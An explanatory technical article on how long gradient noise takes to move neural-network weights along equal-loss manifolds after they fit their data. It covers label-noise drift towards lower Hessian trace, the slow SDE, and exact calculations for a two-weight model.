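# How long noise-driven drift takes, and whether real training runs last long enough for it

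## Equal-loss solutions, gradient noise and the question of training length

Noise-driven drift is a slow movement of a neural network's weights after the network has fitted its training data. A large network can fit the same data with many different weight settings, and the randomness in the usual training method gradually moves the weights from one such setting towards others in a consistent direction. In simple models, researchers can work out theoretically where this movement ends. In practice, how long it takes is the more pressing question, because every real training run stops after a finite number of steps.

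A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. The training loss measures how far the outputs lie from the desired answers, or labels, averaged over the training examples. Its gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Gradient descent lowers the loss by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, again and again. Because a gradient over the whole data set is expensive, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, the batch or minibatch:

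new weights = old weights − η × (gradient on the batch)

The factor η is the learning rate. The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus a random error that averages to zero, called the gradient noise. Larger batches reduce this noise.

An epoch is one pass through the training data. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (Shi, Su and Jordan, 2020) gives a typical example, in which an eight-layer image classifier was trained on the 50,000 training pictures of the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. The batch size was 32, which makes about 1,560 steps per epoch. The learning-rate schedule, or plan for changing the learning rate during training, was 90 epochs at 0.006, then 120 at 0.003 and 190 at 0.0005, about 625,000 steps in all. The training error fell to a plateau at each rate, and each cut in the rate led to a lower plateau. Many practitioners also use early stopping, which means ending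 the run once the error on held-out examples stops improving. A run's seed is the number that fixes its random initial weights and the order of its data.

### The smallest equal-loss manifold

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies a network with two weights, x and y, that multiplies its input by x and then by y. The network's task is to return its input unchanged, and its loss is ½(xy − 1)², so every pair with xy = 1 is perfect, such as (1, 1), (2, ½) or (10, 0.1). These pairs form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Each branch is an equal-loss manifold, which is a connected, smooth set of weight settings that all reach the same minimal training loss.

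If we plot the loss as height above the plane of weights, each branch of the hyperbola is the floor of a valley. The floor is level, but the walls are much steeper in some places than in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. On the hyperbola its rows are (y², 1) and (1, x²), and its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is x² + y². The curvature is zero along the valley and x² + y² across it, which is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The flattest points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

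Sharpness usually refers to how steeply the loss curves around a solution, and here it mostly means the trace of the Hessian. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure. Others use the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. On the hyperbola the two measures are equal. Sharpness affects training directly because gradient descent settles at a point of the valley only if the learning rate η is below 2 divided by the curvature across the valley at that point. With η = 0.1, the point (1, 1) is stable, but (10, 0.1) is not because it needs a learning rate below about 0.02.

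Yet two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. Doubling x and halving y, for example, changes the curvature but not the outputs. Huang and Deng (2026), in the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that the same rescaling works in networks of ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones. A low trace alone is therefore weak evidence that a network will do well on new data.

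Larger networks tend to have larger manifolds of solutions. Fitting n training examples exactly imposes n equations on D weights, and Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, note that the solutions then form a manifold of dimension D − n, provided the equations are independent to first order. The hyperbola has two weights and one equation, so its dimension is 1. A network with a million weights and 50,000 such equations could move in 950,000 dimensions without changing its loss. The smooth manifold is an idealization. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, assume it and motivate the assumption with mode connectivity, the finding that paths of low loss often join solutions from separate runs. Those paths are good evidence that the solutions are connected, but weaker evidence that the loss is exactly the same all the way between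 them.

Without noise, and with very small steps, where a run ends up on the hyperbola depends entirely on where it starts. This limiting case, called gradient flow, keeps x² − y² constant. A run that starts at (2, 0.1) lands near (2.06, 0.49) and stays there. One that starts at (0.5, 1) lands near (0.83, 1.20).

SGD with lasting noise behaves differently. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained this two-weight network with η = 0.01, a single example per batch and a random error added to every label. Each run quickly reached the hyperbola, then moved slowly along it and settled at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it started. In their setting, the average squared size of the noisy gradient on the hyperbola is 4(x² + y²), so the noise is weakest where the valley is flattest.

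The solution that drift favours is whichever one the noise leads to, and this is only sometimes the flattest. Xu and colleagues solved a model with several outputs in which SGD selects the solution with the smallest gradient fluctuations. That solution is the flattest when the label errors are equally strong in all outputs. When they are unequal, SGD selects a solution that is sharper than the flattest one, and the difference can be arbitrarily large.

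### Which noise is at work

The word "noise" has three meanings in this literature, and how long the drift takes depends heavily on which kind of noise is present.

Minibatch noise comes from computing the gradient on a random sample of training examples. It disappears when the network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero and the choice of batch makes no difference.

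Fresh label noise is a new random perturbation of the labels at every step. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this noise. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) adds either +σ or −σ at random to numerical labels and flips categorical labels with a set probability. Because the labels keep changing, the network can never fit them all, and the gradient is not zero even at a perfect pair on the hyperbola. Hofmann identifies this as the important difference from minibatch noise.

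Fixed label noise consists of wrong labels that stay the same throughout training, such as mislabelled pictures in a real data set. A large enough network can memorize these labels, after which they add no more gradient noise than correct labels do.

The distinction between fresh and fixed noise is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Blanc and colleagues observe that perturbing each label by +δ or −δ at random is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set that holds every input twice, with two contradictory labels. Those labels never change, but the noise lasts because no network can fit both. The drift therefore depends on whether the network can memorize the errors.

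Authors often use "label noise" for all of this. Xu and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean either injected noise or static errors that the model cannot fit. Li, Wen and Lyu use the term for the condition that the covariance of the gradient noise is a constant multiple of the Hessian. Huang and Deng distinguish labels that are perturbed anew during training from labels that are corrupted once and then held fixed, and they warn against reading the results for fresh noise as a universal drift towards the flattest minimum. A theorem about fresh label noise provides little information about how fast a network drifts once it has memorized its data.

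### How long each movement takes

When the learning rate is small, the weights move on three distinct timescales, all of which appear in the paper by Li, Wang and Arora.

Reaching the manifold takes on the order of 1/η steps. Near the manifold, each step shrinks the remaining distance by a fraction equal to η times the curvature. At (1, 1) with η = 0.01, that fraction is 2 per cent, so the distance shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) in about 50 steps.

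Drifting along the manifold takes on the order of 1/η² steps, because the systematic sideways movement per step is proportional to η².

Jumping to a separate basin takes far longer. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which noiseless training ends at the same minimum or, here, on the same valley floor. The two branches of the hyperbola lie in different basins, and any continuous path between them must cross a point where xy = 0 and the loss is ½. Noise has to push the weights up to that loss against the gradient. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) proved in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* that the average time for SGD to reach the global minimum past such obstacles grows exponentially in 1/η. They ran SGD 500 times at each learning rate on a test function with three valleys, and the predicted slope fitted the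 measured times closely. Shi and colleagues had found the same exponential form for a continuous-time approximation of SGD.

With every unknown constant set to 1, the orders of magnitude are these:

| Learning rate η | Reach the manifold, 1/η | Drift along it, 1/η² | Jump to another basin, e^(1/η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 100 steps | about 22,000 steps |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | about 3 × 10⁴³ steps |
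| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | about 2 × 10⁴³⁴ steps |

The constants are not really 1, and weak noise alone can make the drift take a hundred times longer. For squared-error loss, where the noise grows and shrinks with the loss, *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) derives an escape rate that depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier, so jumps follow a power law instead of the exponential law. Jumps may well matter early in training, at high learning rates, but what follows concerns only the drift.

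### What a short run leaves to the seed

The drift time is the number of steps in which drift shrinks the distance to the favoured solution by a factor e. After a tenth of a drift time on the manifold, about 90 per cent of the original distance remains. After ten drift times, the point where the run landed has almost no effect on its position. The two noiseless runs above, at (2.06, 0.49) and (0.83, 1.20), would both end at (1, 1) if lasting noise acted on them for long enough. If they stop early, the seed and the path of early training help determine each run's final solution. We therefore need to know how many steps the drift takes and whether real training runs last that long.

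Every point on the hyperbola computes the same function, so whether training lasts long enough for drift along it makes no difference to the output. In larger networks, points on the same manifold agree on the training examples but can disagree on all other inputs. Blanc and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to draw a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, five random initializations gave five curves that passed through all the points but differed markedly from one another in between. With fresh label noise, ten initializations all gave simple curves, close to straight lines from point to point. The curves became simple long after the training error had dropped to near zero, so a run stopped when the error first got that low would not have produced them.

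Models that do almost equally well on familiar data can follow different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: one accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the other if its brackets nest properly. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings of the same sort. On strings where the rules conflict, such as one that opens with a closing bracket but has equal numbers of each, most models split between the two rules, while a few judged by the first symbol alone. Depth and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) most influenced which rule a model followed, but the seed also mattered.

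*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in every application it examines, models with equal scores on ordinary held-out data performed differently on stress tests. Something as arbitrary as the random seed could cause the difference. The paper includes learning-rate schedules among the choices engineers make for convenience that can change a model's behaviour in this way.

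None of this proves that an unfinished drift is the cause. Models of different depth have different weights and cannot lie on the same manifold, and even among the bracket models of one design, nobody has shown that a path of equal loss connects the groups. An unfinished drift is still possible, because the bracket models trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, for which 1/η² is 100 million steps, and their accuracy had levelled off after at most 900,000 examples.

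## Why noise moves the weights along an equal-loss manifold, and how slowly

A training run that has reached an equal-loss manifold, the floor of a valley in the loss, can drift along it in a consistent direction, even though the gradient there is zero and the gradient noise averages to zero. The noise keeps pushing the weights a short way up the valley walls. Wherever the valley widens or narrows, the walls slope slightly along the valley as well as across it, so the gradient on the walls also moves the weights along the valley.

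### A valley whose walls change steepness

The simplest case is a straight valley. Let u be the position along it, v the distance from its floor, and

L(u, v) = ½ h(u) v²

Every point with v = 0 has zero loss, so the valley floor is an equal-loss manifold. The loss's curvature across the valley is h(u). The gradient has a component h(u)v across the valley and a component ½h′(u)v² along it, where h′ is the rate at which h changes with u.

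Suppose that every batch gradient contains a random error across the valley, with mean zero and variance q. The SGD updates are then

new v = (1 − ηh) v − η × error

new u = u − ½ η h′ v²

Across the valley, each step removes a fraction ηh of the distance v and adds a new random kick. This is a discrete version of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a quantity that random kicks disturb and a spring-like force pulls back. The effect of the starting value fades in about 1/(ηh) steps. After that, v jitters around zero with a variance s at which the kicks and the pull balance:

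s = (1 − ηh)² s + η² q, which gives s = ηq / (h(2 − ηh)), or about ηq/(2h) for small η

The variance of the jitter is therefore proportional to η, and its typical size to √η.

Along the valley, the update contains v², which is never negative. The jitter averages to zero, but its square averages to s, so the average step along the valley is

−½ η h′ s ≈ −η² q h′ / (4h)

One factor of η comes from the update rule and the other from the variance of the jitter. The minus sign means u moves towards smaller h, where the valley is wider.

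The quantity h′ is a third derivative of the loss, taken twice across the valley and once along it. In a network with many weights, the full array of third derivatives plays the same role, describing how the Hessian changes as the weights move. If the valley has the same width everywhere, h′ is zero, and kicks across the valley produce no drift, however strong they are.

Take h(u) = 1 + u², with the run at u = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and q = 2. A single kick then moves v by about 0.014. The jitter in v has a typical size of 0.07 and relaxes in about 50 steps. The drift in u is 0.00005 per step, about 280 times smaller than one kick. This drift eventually matters because the kicks across the valley largely cancel, while nothing pulls u back. The drift is also steady, even though v² fluctuates from step to step, because the jitter renews itself about every 1/η steps and the drift takes on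 the order of 1/η² steps, so it averages over roughly 1/η independent samples of v².

Drift along the manifold requires persistent movement across the valley, which can also occur without noise. In slides on their 2021 paper, Li, Wang and Arora cite a similar result for noiseless gradient descent on √L, the square root of the loss. The gradient of √L does not shrink near the valley floor, so the weights keep jumping from one side of the valley to the other. They also drift along the manifold over about 1/η² steps, in this case towards points where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is smaller.

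The derivation requires the loss to rise quadratically away from the manifold. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) treats minima where the loss grows as the m-th power of the distance, and the jitter there scales as η^(1/m) instead of η^(1/2). With fourth-power growth and η = 0.0001, the jitter is roughly ten times larger, and its relaxation time rises from about 10,000 steps (1/η) to about a million (η^(−1.5)). The theorems below exclude such places by assuming that the Hessian has the same number of non-zero eigenvalues everywhere on the manifold.

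### Fresh label noise and the Hessian trace

For squared-error loss, fresh label noise produces stronger gradient noise in directions where the loss curves more steeply. Write f for the network's output on example i, y for the correct label and ε for the random perturbation to the label. The gradient on that example is (f − y − ε) times the gradient of f. On the manifold, f equals y, so this reduces to −ε times the gradient of f. If ε has variance σ² and the batch holds B examples, the covariance of the gradient noise is σ²/B times a matrix that averages the products of the output gradients over the data.

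That matrix is also the Hessian of the loss at a perfect fit. The Hessian has one other part, but it contains the errors f − y as a factor and vanishes when they do. The noise covariance is therefore c times the Hessian, with c = σ²/B. In the straight valley this means q = ch. Steeper walls pull the weights back harder but also receive stronger kicks, and the two effects cancel: the variance of the jitter is about ηc/2 whatever the value of h. The drift becomes

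−η² c h′ / 4 per step

Blanc and colleagues identified this cancellation as the crucial step in their analysis. With many weights, the jitter has the same size in every direction across the manifold, so a change in curvature counts equally in each direction. The sum of these changes is the slope of the Hessian trace. They write the quantity that falls as the squared length of the output gradient, averaged over the training examples. This equals the Hessian trace at zero training error when the loss includes the usual factor of ½.

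Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, expressed the same drift as ordinary gradient descent on a modified loss. They proved that SGD with fresh label noise approaches a stationary point, a place where the slope is zero, of

L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B

For small η, R is close to a quarter of the Hessian trace. One gradient descent step on the extra term λR therefore moves the weights by −η²σ²/(4B) times the slope of the trace, which matches the valley calculation. Halving the learning rate cuts the drift per step to a quarter, doubling the batch size halves it, and doubling the size of the label perturbations quadruples it.

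At larger learning rates the exact formula for R differs from the trace. If the Hessian has eigenvalues a₁, a₂ and so on, R is the sum over all of them of

−(1/2η) ln(1 − ηa/2) = a/4 + ηa²/16 + η²a³/48 + …

The higher terms penalize large eigenvalues more heavily than small ones. The push against an eigenvalue a is 1/(1 − ηa/2) times as strong as in the small-η formula. This factor is 2 when ηa = 1 and 20 when ηa = 1.9. As ηa approaches 2, the limit of stability, R behaves like the largest eigenvalue instead of the trace. The proof requires the learning rate to stay a fixed margin below that limit. So the rule that drift time scales as 1/η² holds for small learning rates, and a run close to the stability limit drifts faster than the rule predicts.

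### From a local push to a full description

Theorists extended the drift result over two years from a short stretch of movement to the whole journey along the manifold.

Blanc and colleagues started from a point with zero training error where the sharpness still has a slope along the manifold. They proved that, for any sufficiently small η, SGD with fresh label noise almost certainly moves at least a constant times η^0.4 away within η^(−1.6) steps, and that the sharpness falls by a similar amount. If the sharpness has no slope there, the weights stay within η^0.44 of the starting point for the same period. The exponents fit the derivation, because η² per step over η^(−1.6) steps makes η^0.4. But this covers only the beginning of the drift. At η = 0.01, with all constants set to 1, the weights move about 0.16 in 1,600 steps, while the jitter alone is about 0.1. The theorem describes a smaller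 part of the drift as the learning rate decreases. Damian and colleagues add that, in networks with many weights, the movement must be too small to affect the model's predictions.

Their own proof combines many such short stretches. Near a chosen reference point, they split the weights' path into gradient descent on L + λR, zero-mean jitter, and a small remainder. Then they pick a new reference point further along and repeat. Each stretch lowers L + λR by at least some minimum amount, and since this quantity cannot fall forever, the run must at some point come close to a point where the gradient of L + λR is nearly zero.

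Damian and colleagues measure how close a point is to stationary by the slope of L/λ + R, in which the sharpness term keeps its full weight. They don't use the slope of L + λR because λ is small, so every minimum of the training loss, including the sharp ones, is already nearly stationary for it. The jitter keeps the weights from settling at a stationary point, so the theorem only requires them to come within a distance γ of a point where the slope of L/λ + R is at most ε.

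On the order of η^(−1) λ^(−1−δ) steps suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors, where δ is between 0 and ½ and depends on how flat the loss can become near its minima. With σ and B held constant, λ is proportional to η, so the bound scales as η^(−2−δ). At δ = ½ this is η^(−2.5), which is ten times 1/η² when η = 0.01. For δ = ½ the bound also grows as ε^(−6), so halving the permitted slope ε can multiply it by 64. The bound is an upper limit on the number of steps needed to first reach such a point, so a real run may be much faster. Its hidden factors grow with the number of weights and the number of examples.

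Li, Wang and Arora replaced the chain of short stretches with one equation for the entire path. They used a theorem from Katzenberger's *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential-Equation Forced onto a Manifold* (1991). The theorem describes how a random process moves when a force pulls it towards a manifold of resting points, in the limit where the force becomes infinitely strong.

SGD fits this description if we measure time in units of 1/η² steps. The gradient is scaled by η at each step, so its total strength over one unit is 1/η, which goes to infinity as η goes to zero. The noise adds variance proportional to η² at each step, so the variance it adds per unit of time stays finite. In the limit, the gradient holds the weights on the manifold and only the noise moves them. Katzenberger's theorem did not express this movement in terms of the loss, and it required a condition that is hard to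 check for SGD. Li, Wang and Arora derived formulas for the movement in terms of the loss and gave a version of the theorem that is easier to apply.

The older continuous approximation of SGD counts each step as a time η and is accurate for about 1/η steps. Over that many steps, the drift adds up to only η²/η = η. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, cite this limitation as their reason for working on the longer timescale.

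### The slow SDE, term by term

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a quantity that changes at each instant by a predictable part and a random part. Li, Wang and Arora derived one, called the slow SDE, for movement along the manifold. It follows a projection of the weights instead of the weights themselves.

For any setting x of the weights near the manifold, let Φ(x) be the point where noiseless gradient flow from x lands. If the manifold is the hyperbola xy = 1, for example, Φ maps (2, 0.1) to about (2.06, 0.49). Following the gradient does not change the landing point, so tracking Φ(x) filters out the fast return to the manifold and leaves only the effect of the noise.

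In the straight valley, a run that noise has pushed from the floor at u to a height v slides slightly towards the wider part on its way down, landing at about u − h′v²/(4h). A kick of variance η²q therefore shifts the landing point by −η²qh′/(4h) on average. We get the same drift as before without calculating the jitter.

To first order, Φ projects a small push orthogonally onto the manifold's tangent directions, so a push along the manifold changes Φ by the push's full length, and a perpendicular push changes Φ only at second order. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, explain how training performs this projection. When a push moves the weights off the manifold, the gradient at the next step is no longer zero, and gradient descent moves them back. Because the gradient is much stronger than the drift, only the part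 of the push along the manifold remains.

For the general equation, let H be the Hessian and P the projection onto the tangent directions. We can divide the covariance of the gradient noise into a part Σ∥ along the manifold, a part Σ⊥ across it and a part Σ× that records any correlation between the two. Write D[M] for the vector that results from applying the third derivatives of the loss to a matrix M, and H⁺ for the inverse of H restricted to the directions where the curvature is not zero. The position Y on the manifold then follows

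dY = Σ∥^½ dW − ½ H⁺D[Σ∥] dt − P D[H⁺Σ×] dt − ½ P D[S] dt

where dW is a random increment, dt is a short time in units of 1/η² steps, and S solves HS + SH = Σ⊥.

| Term | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Σ∥^½ dW | noise along the manifold | random wandering |
| ½ H⁺D[Σ∥] dt | curved shape of the manifold | keeps the wandering point on the manifold |
| P D[H⁺Σ×] dt | correlated noise along and across a curved manifold | drift |
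| ½ P D[S] dt | jitter across the manifold | drift towards lower sharpness, as the current jitter weighs it |

The compensation term H⁺D[Σ∥] is necessary because a straight step along a tangent leaves a curved surface. It depends only on the shape of the manifold and does not push the weights toward flat or sharp solutions. The correlation term vanishes if the manifold is straight or if the noise along it is independent of the noise across it.

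The last term generalizes the valley derivation. The matrix S is the covariance of the jitter divided by η, and the equation HS + SH = Σ⊥ balances the pull against the kicks. With a single direction across the valley, this equation reduces to 2hS = q, so S = q/(2h) and the last term becomes −qh′/(4h) per unit of time.

### Label noise drifts, isotropic noise also wanders

With fresh label noise, most of the equation disappears. The kicks point along the gradients of the outputs on the training examples. Moving along the manifold leaves all these outputs unchanged, so the kicks have no component in that direction. Both Σ∥ and Σ× are zero, S is c/2 times the identity across the manifold, and Li, Wang and Arora obtain

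dY = −¼ P ∇ tr(cH) dt

In the limit of small η, the drift has no random term, so two runs that reach the manifold at the same point follow the same path, even if they draw different label perturbations and see the examples in a different order. The trace never increases along that path.

Isotropic noise has the same strength in every direction, as when one adds independent random numbers to all the components of the gradient. It still makes the weights drift, this time down the slope of the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, but it also moves them randomly along the manifold by a distance of order η per step. After 1/η² steps, this random walk has covered a distance of order η × √(1/η²) = 1. The drift and the random walk therefore act on the same timescale, and lowering the learning rate slows both without making the drift dominate.

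The straight valley illustrates how weak the preference is. With q = 1, the drift is −¼ times the slope of ln h, while the variance of the wandering grows by 1 per unit of time. In a valley of finite length, the time a run spends near each point is, in the long term, proportional to 1/√h, so it spends only twice as long near a point of curvature 1 as near a point of curvature 4. (The corollary for isotropic noise in the paper by Li, Wang and Arora has a factor ½ in front of the drift, but their general equation gives ¼.) After a long run with such noise, the final position no longer depends on the starting point, but it still depends on the random kicks along the way.

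Shalova and colleagues compared several ways of adding noise and found that the number of steps the drift takes depends on how the noise enters the loss. One of their cases is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Its random numbers enter the loss nonlinearly, so they change the average gradient directly rather than through the jitter. The drift takes about 1/(ησ²) steps, where σ² is now the variance of the dropout noise, which makes it faster than drift from label noise by a factor of 1/η. In a demonstration with η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, the two formulas give 1,000 steps for dropout-type noise and 10,000 for label-type noise.

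Shalova and colleagues proved that when the network fits the data perfectly, minibatch noise alone does not move the weights along the manifold on either timescale. Their proof covers a version of SGD that decides independently for each example whether to include it in a batch. Adding minibatch noise to label noise does not change the limiting path either. Any selection by minibatch noise alone has to happen before the weights reach the manifold, or on data that the network cannot fit completely.

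### Drift that never arrives

Under label noise, the drift reduces a fixed quantity, the trace, but under general noise there may be no such quantity. Li, Wen and Lyu describe the drift as a semi-gradient. At each point it reduces sharpness, counting directions with stronger jitter at that point more heavily, but it ignores how the jitter will change as the weights move.

Damian and colleagues built an example in which the weighting changes as the weights move. It has six weights, x, y and z₁ to z₄, and thirteen training examples, all with the label 0. One example has the output x² + y² − 1, which keeps the point (x, y) on a circle of radius 1. Others come in contradictory pairs, such as (1 − y)z₁ − 1 and (1 − y)z₁ + 1, so the minibatch noise persists. The remaining examples keep most of the z weights close to zero, and the position on the circle determines which of them are free to move.

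At x = 1, y = 0, the weight z₁ is free, and the jitter concentrates there. The curvature along z₁ is proportional to (1 − x)² + 2(1 − y)², which falls as y increases, so the drift raises y. At (0, 1), the jitter has moved to another of the z weights, and the curvature along that weight falls as x decreases, so the drift lowers x. At (−1, 0) the drift lowers y, and at (0, −1) it raises x again. When Damian and colleagues ran minibatch SGD on this problem, the point (x, y) kept circling anticlockwise, with x following a cosine curve and y a sine curve.

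They designed the example to have this property, so it is not evidence that large networks behave the same way. But it does rule out a general theorem that SGD noise always leads to a final, preferred solution. Such a problem has no preferred solution, so the drift time defined earlier has no meaning there, and training longer changes the solution without bringing it closer to a final one.

### The constant in front of 1/η²

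In the theorem by Li, Wang and Arora, T is fixed before the learning rate η goes to zero. After T/η² steps, the probability distribution of the weights approaches that of the slow SDE at time T. This is true for T = 0.01, when the weights have hardly moved, and for T = 1,000. The theorem therefore shows that drift time should be measured in units of 1/η² steps, but not how many of those units the drift takes.

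In the paper's strongest application, Li, Wang and Arora studied a model that learns a linear function of d inputs, of which only κ matter, and that represents each coefficient as a difference of two squares, u² − v². With fresh label noise, the model finds the correct function from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, starting from almost any initial weights. Gradient descent without noise, in a regime with very large initial weights, needs a number proportional to d. So in this model the drift determines whether the function is learned. But the same gap remains, because the theorem guarantees only that for every desired accuracy there exist a number T and a maximum learning rate η₀ such that T/η² steps are enough whenever the learning rate η is below η₀, without giving a value for T or η₀.

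Letting η go to zero raises a separate problem, because real runs use a nonzero learning rate. Gu and colleagues developed a proof technique that gives the first numerical bound on the error of the slow SDE for SGD. For Adam and similar optimizers, Li, Wen and Lyu proved a bound of order η^0.25, up to logarithmic factors. Even at η = 0.0001, η^0.25 is 0.1, and it is multiplied by an unknown constant, so we can't conclude from the bound alone that the equation is accurate at the learning rates people use. The true error may be much smaller.

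The straight valley shows what one would have to know to turn T into a number of steps. With label noise, and close to the flattest point, h′ is roughly h″ times the remaining distance, where h″ describes how quickly the sharpness rises on either side. The distance then shrinks by a factor e in

4 / (η² c h″) steps, with c = σ²/B

For h = 1 + u², η = 0.01 and c = 1, this drift time is 20,000 steps, and making the label perturbations a tenth as large raises it to 2 million. If the sharpness is h = 1 + u⁴ instead, h″ is zero at the flattest point, so there is no single drift time. Each further tenfold reduction in the remaining distance takes a hundred times as many steps as the one before. In all these cases, the number of steps is proportional to 1/η².

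## Lasting and fading noise in a two-parameter model

How many steps the drift takes depends on the strength of the noise and on whether it lasts. For the network with two weights, x and y, whose perfect solutions form the hyperbola xy = 1, both effects can be calculated exactly. Hofmann adds fresh label noise to this network, so the loss at each step is

½(xy − 1 − ξ)²

where ξ is a new random number with mean zero and variance σ².

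### The imbalance shrinks at every step

Let r = xy − 1 be the true error and ρ = r − ξ the noisy error that enters the gradient. One step of SGD gives

new x = x − ηρy

new y = y − ηρx

Adding and subtracting these two lines shows that the step multiplies x + y by 1 − ηρ and x − y by 1 + ηρ. The imbalance Δ = x² − y² is the product of x + y and x − y, so

new Δ = (1 − η²ρ²) Δ

This identity is exact. When ηρ = 0.1, the sum falls by 10 per cent, the difference rises by 10 per cent, and their product falls by 1 per cent. When ηρ = −0.1, the sum rises and the difference falls, but the product still falls by 1 per cent, so errors of opposite sign don't cancel. The imbalance could grow only if |ηρ| exceeded √2, which for η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1 would take a label perturbation of about 140 standard deviations.

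The sharpness on the hyperbola is √(Δ² + 4), so the solution gets flatter as the imbalance shrinks. The flattest points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have Δ = 0.

### Steps to balance with lasting noise

For small ηρ, each step lowers the logarithm of Δ by about η²ρ². The drift time is therefore 1 divided by η² times the average of ρ². To find that average, we need the size of the jitter in r. Near (1, 1), the update for the error is approximately

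new r = (1 − 2η) r + 2ηξ

The variance v of r settles where v = (1 − 2η)²v + 4η²σ², which gives v = ησ²/(1 − η). The new perturbation ξ is independent of r, so ρ² averages v + σ² = σ²/(1 − η), and

drift time = (1 − η) / (η²σ²) steps

The general formula for a valley, 4/(η²ch″), gives the same answer for small η. With c = σ² and h″ = 4 at the point (1, 1), it reduces to 1/(η²σ²). The extra factor 1 − η agrees with the large-learning-rate correction that Damian and colleagues derived, in which a curvature of 2 strengthens the drift by a factor of 1/(1 − η).

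Suppose a run has reached the hyperbola at x = 2, y = 0.5, where Δ = 3.75. Shrinking Δ to 0.01 takes ln(375), or about 5.9, drift times. With label perturbations of σ = 0.1, a tenth of the target value, the formula gives:

| Learning rate η | Drift time in steps | Steps from Δ = 3.75 to Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | about 53,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 million | about 5.9 million |
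| 0.001 | about 100 million | about 590 million |

Averaging the gradient over a batch of B independently perturbed labels divides σ² by B, so at η = 0.01 a batch of 100 would raise the drift time to about 100 million steps.

Six drift times is a strict standard. After one drift time the run is near (1.38, 0.72) and its sharpness has fallen from 4.25 to 2.43. After two it is near (1.13, 0.88) with a sharpness of 2.06, only 3 per cent above the minimum of 2. The sharpness levels off early because, close to balance, its excess over 2 is roughly proportional to Δ². Someone tracking only the sharpness would conclude that the drift had finished after two drift times, although Δ is still 0.5 at that point.

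The drift takes nearly the same time whatever random perturbations a run receives. At η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, two runs from the same point would typically differ in Δ by about 2 per cent after one drift time, because each has averaged ρ² over thousands of steps. The noise also multiplies Δ instead of adding to it, so it can't unbalance a run that has become balanced.

### Simulations and the limit of stability

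Hofmann measured the average shrinkage in simulations with σ between 0.01 and 0.08. Below the stability limit, the simulations matched the formula closely.

The table's first row needs a correction. A point on the hyperbola is stable only if its sharpness is below 2/η, which is 4 at η = 0.5. The sharpness at (2, 0.5) is 4.25, so the run can't settle there. Its error grows and changes sign at every step, and each swing reduces Δ until the run is back on the stable part of the hyperbola. Hofmann's formula for such a burst, which ignores noise, gives Δ ≈ 3.2 at the end. Drift is also faster than average where the sharpness is high, since the general rate is η²σ²/(1 − η × sharpness/2). With both effects, the run takes roughly 1,000 steps instead of 1,200.

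The formula fails as η approaches 1, where even (1, 1) becomes unstable. Because the formula treats the jitter as a small disturbance, its predicted jitter grows without limit and its drift time falls to zero. Nonlinear terms in the update actually keep the jitter finite. Hofmann's calculation for η = 1 gives a shrinkage of 0.676σ per step, or a drift time of about 150 steps when σ = 0.01. At η = 0.999 and the same noise, the simple formula gives 10 steps, while the corrected formula still gives about 150.

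Hofmann derived the correction by replacing the discrete steps with a continuous random process and did not prove that the replacement is exact. The simulations support the correction for weak noise. At the learning rate nearest the limit, the measured shrinkage was 0.99 times the prediction with σ = 0.01, but 1.35 times with σ = 0.08.

### When the error dies out

Now remove the label noise. The same identity holds with r in place of ρ:

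new Δ = (1 − η²r²) Δ

Gradient descent drives r to zero, and then Δ stops changing. Near the hyperbola, each step multiplies r by 1 − ηh, where h is the sharpness, so the squares of the errors form a geometric series. Their sum is about r²/(2ηh), with r the starting error. The total reduction in ln Δ over an endless run is therefore

η² × r²/(2ηh) = ηr²/(2h)

With η = 0.01, a starting error of 1 and a sharpness of about 4, this is 0.00125. Hofmann's more precise integral, which allows for the change in curvature on the way to the hyperbola, gives 0.001 for a start near (2.15, 0.93), where xy = 2 and Δ = 3.75. The run loses about 0.1 per cent of its imbalance, nearly all in the first 60 steps, and settles at Δ ≈ 3.746. With lasting noise of σ = 0.1, the same run would lose another 0.1 per cent every 1,000 steps.

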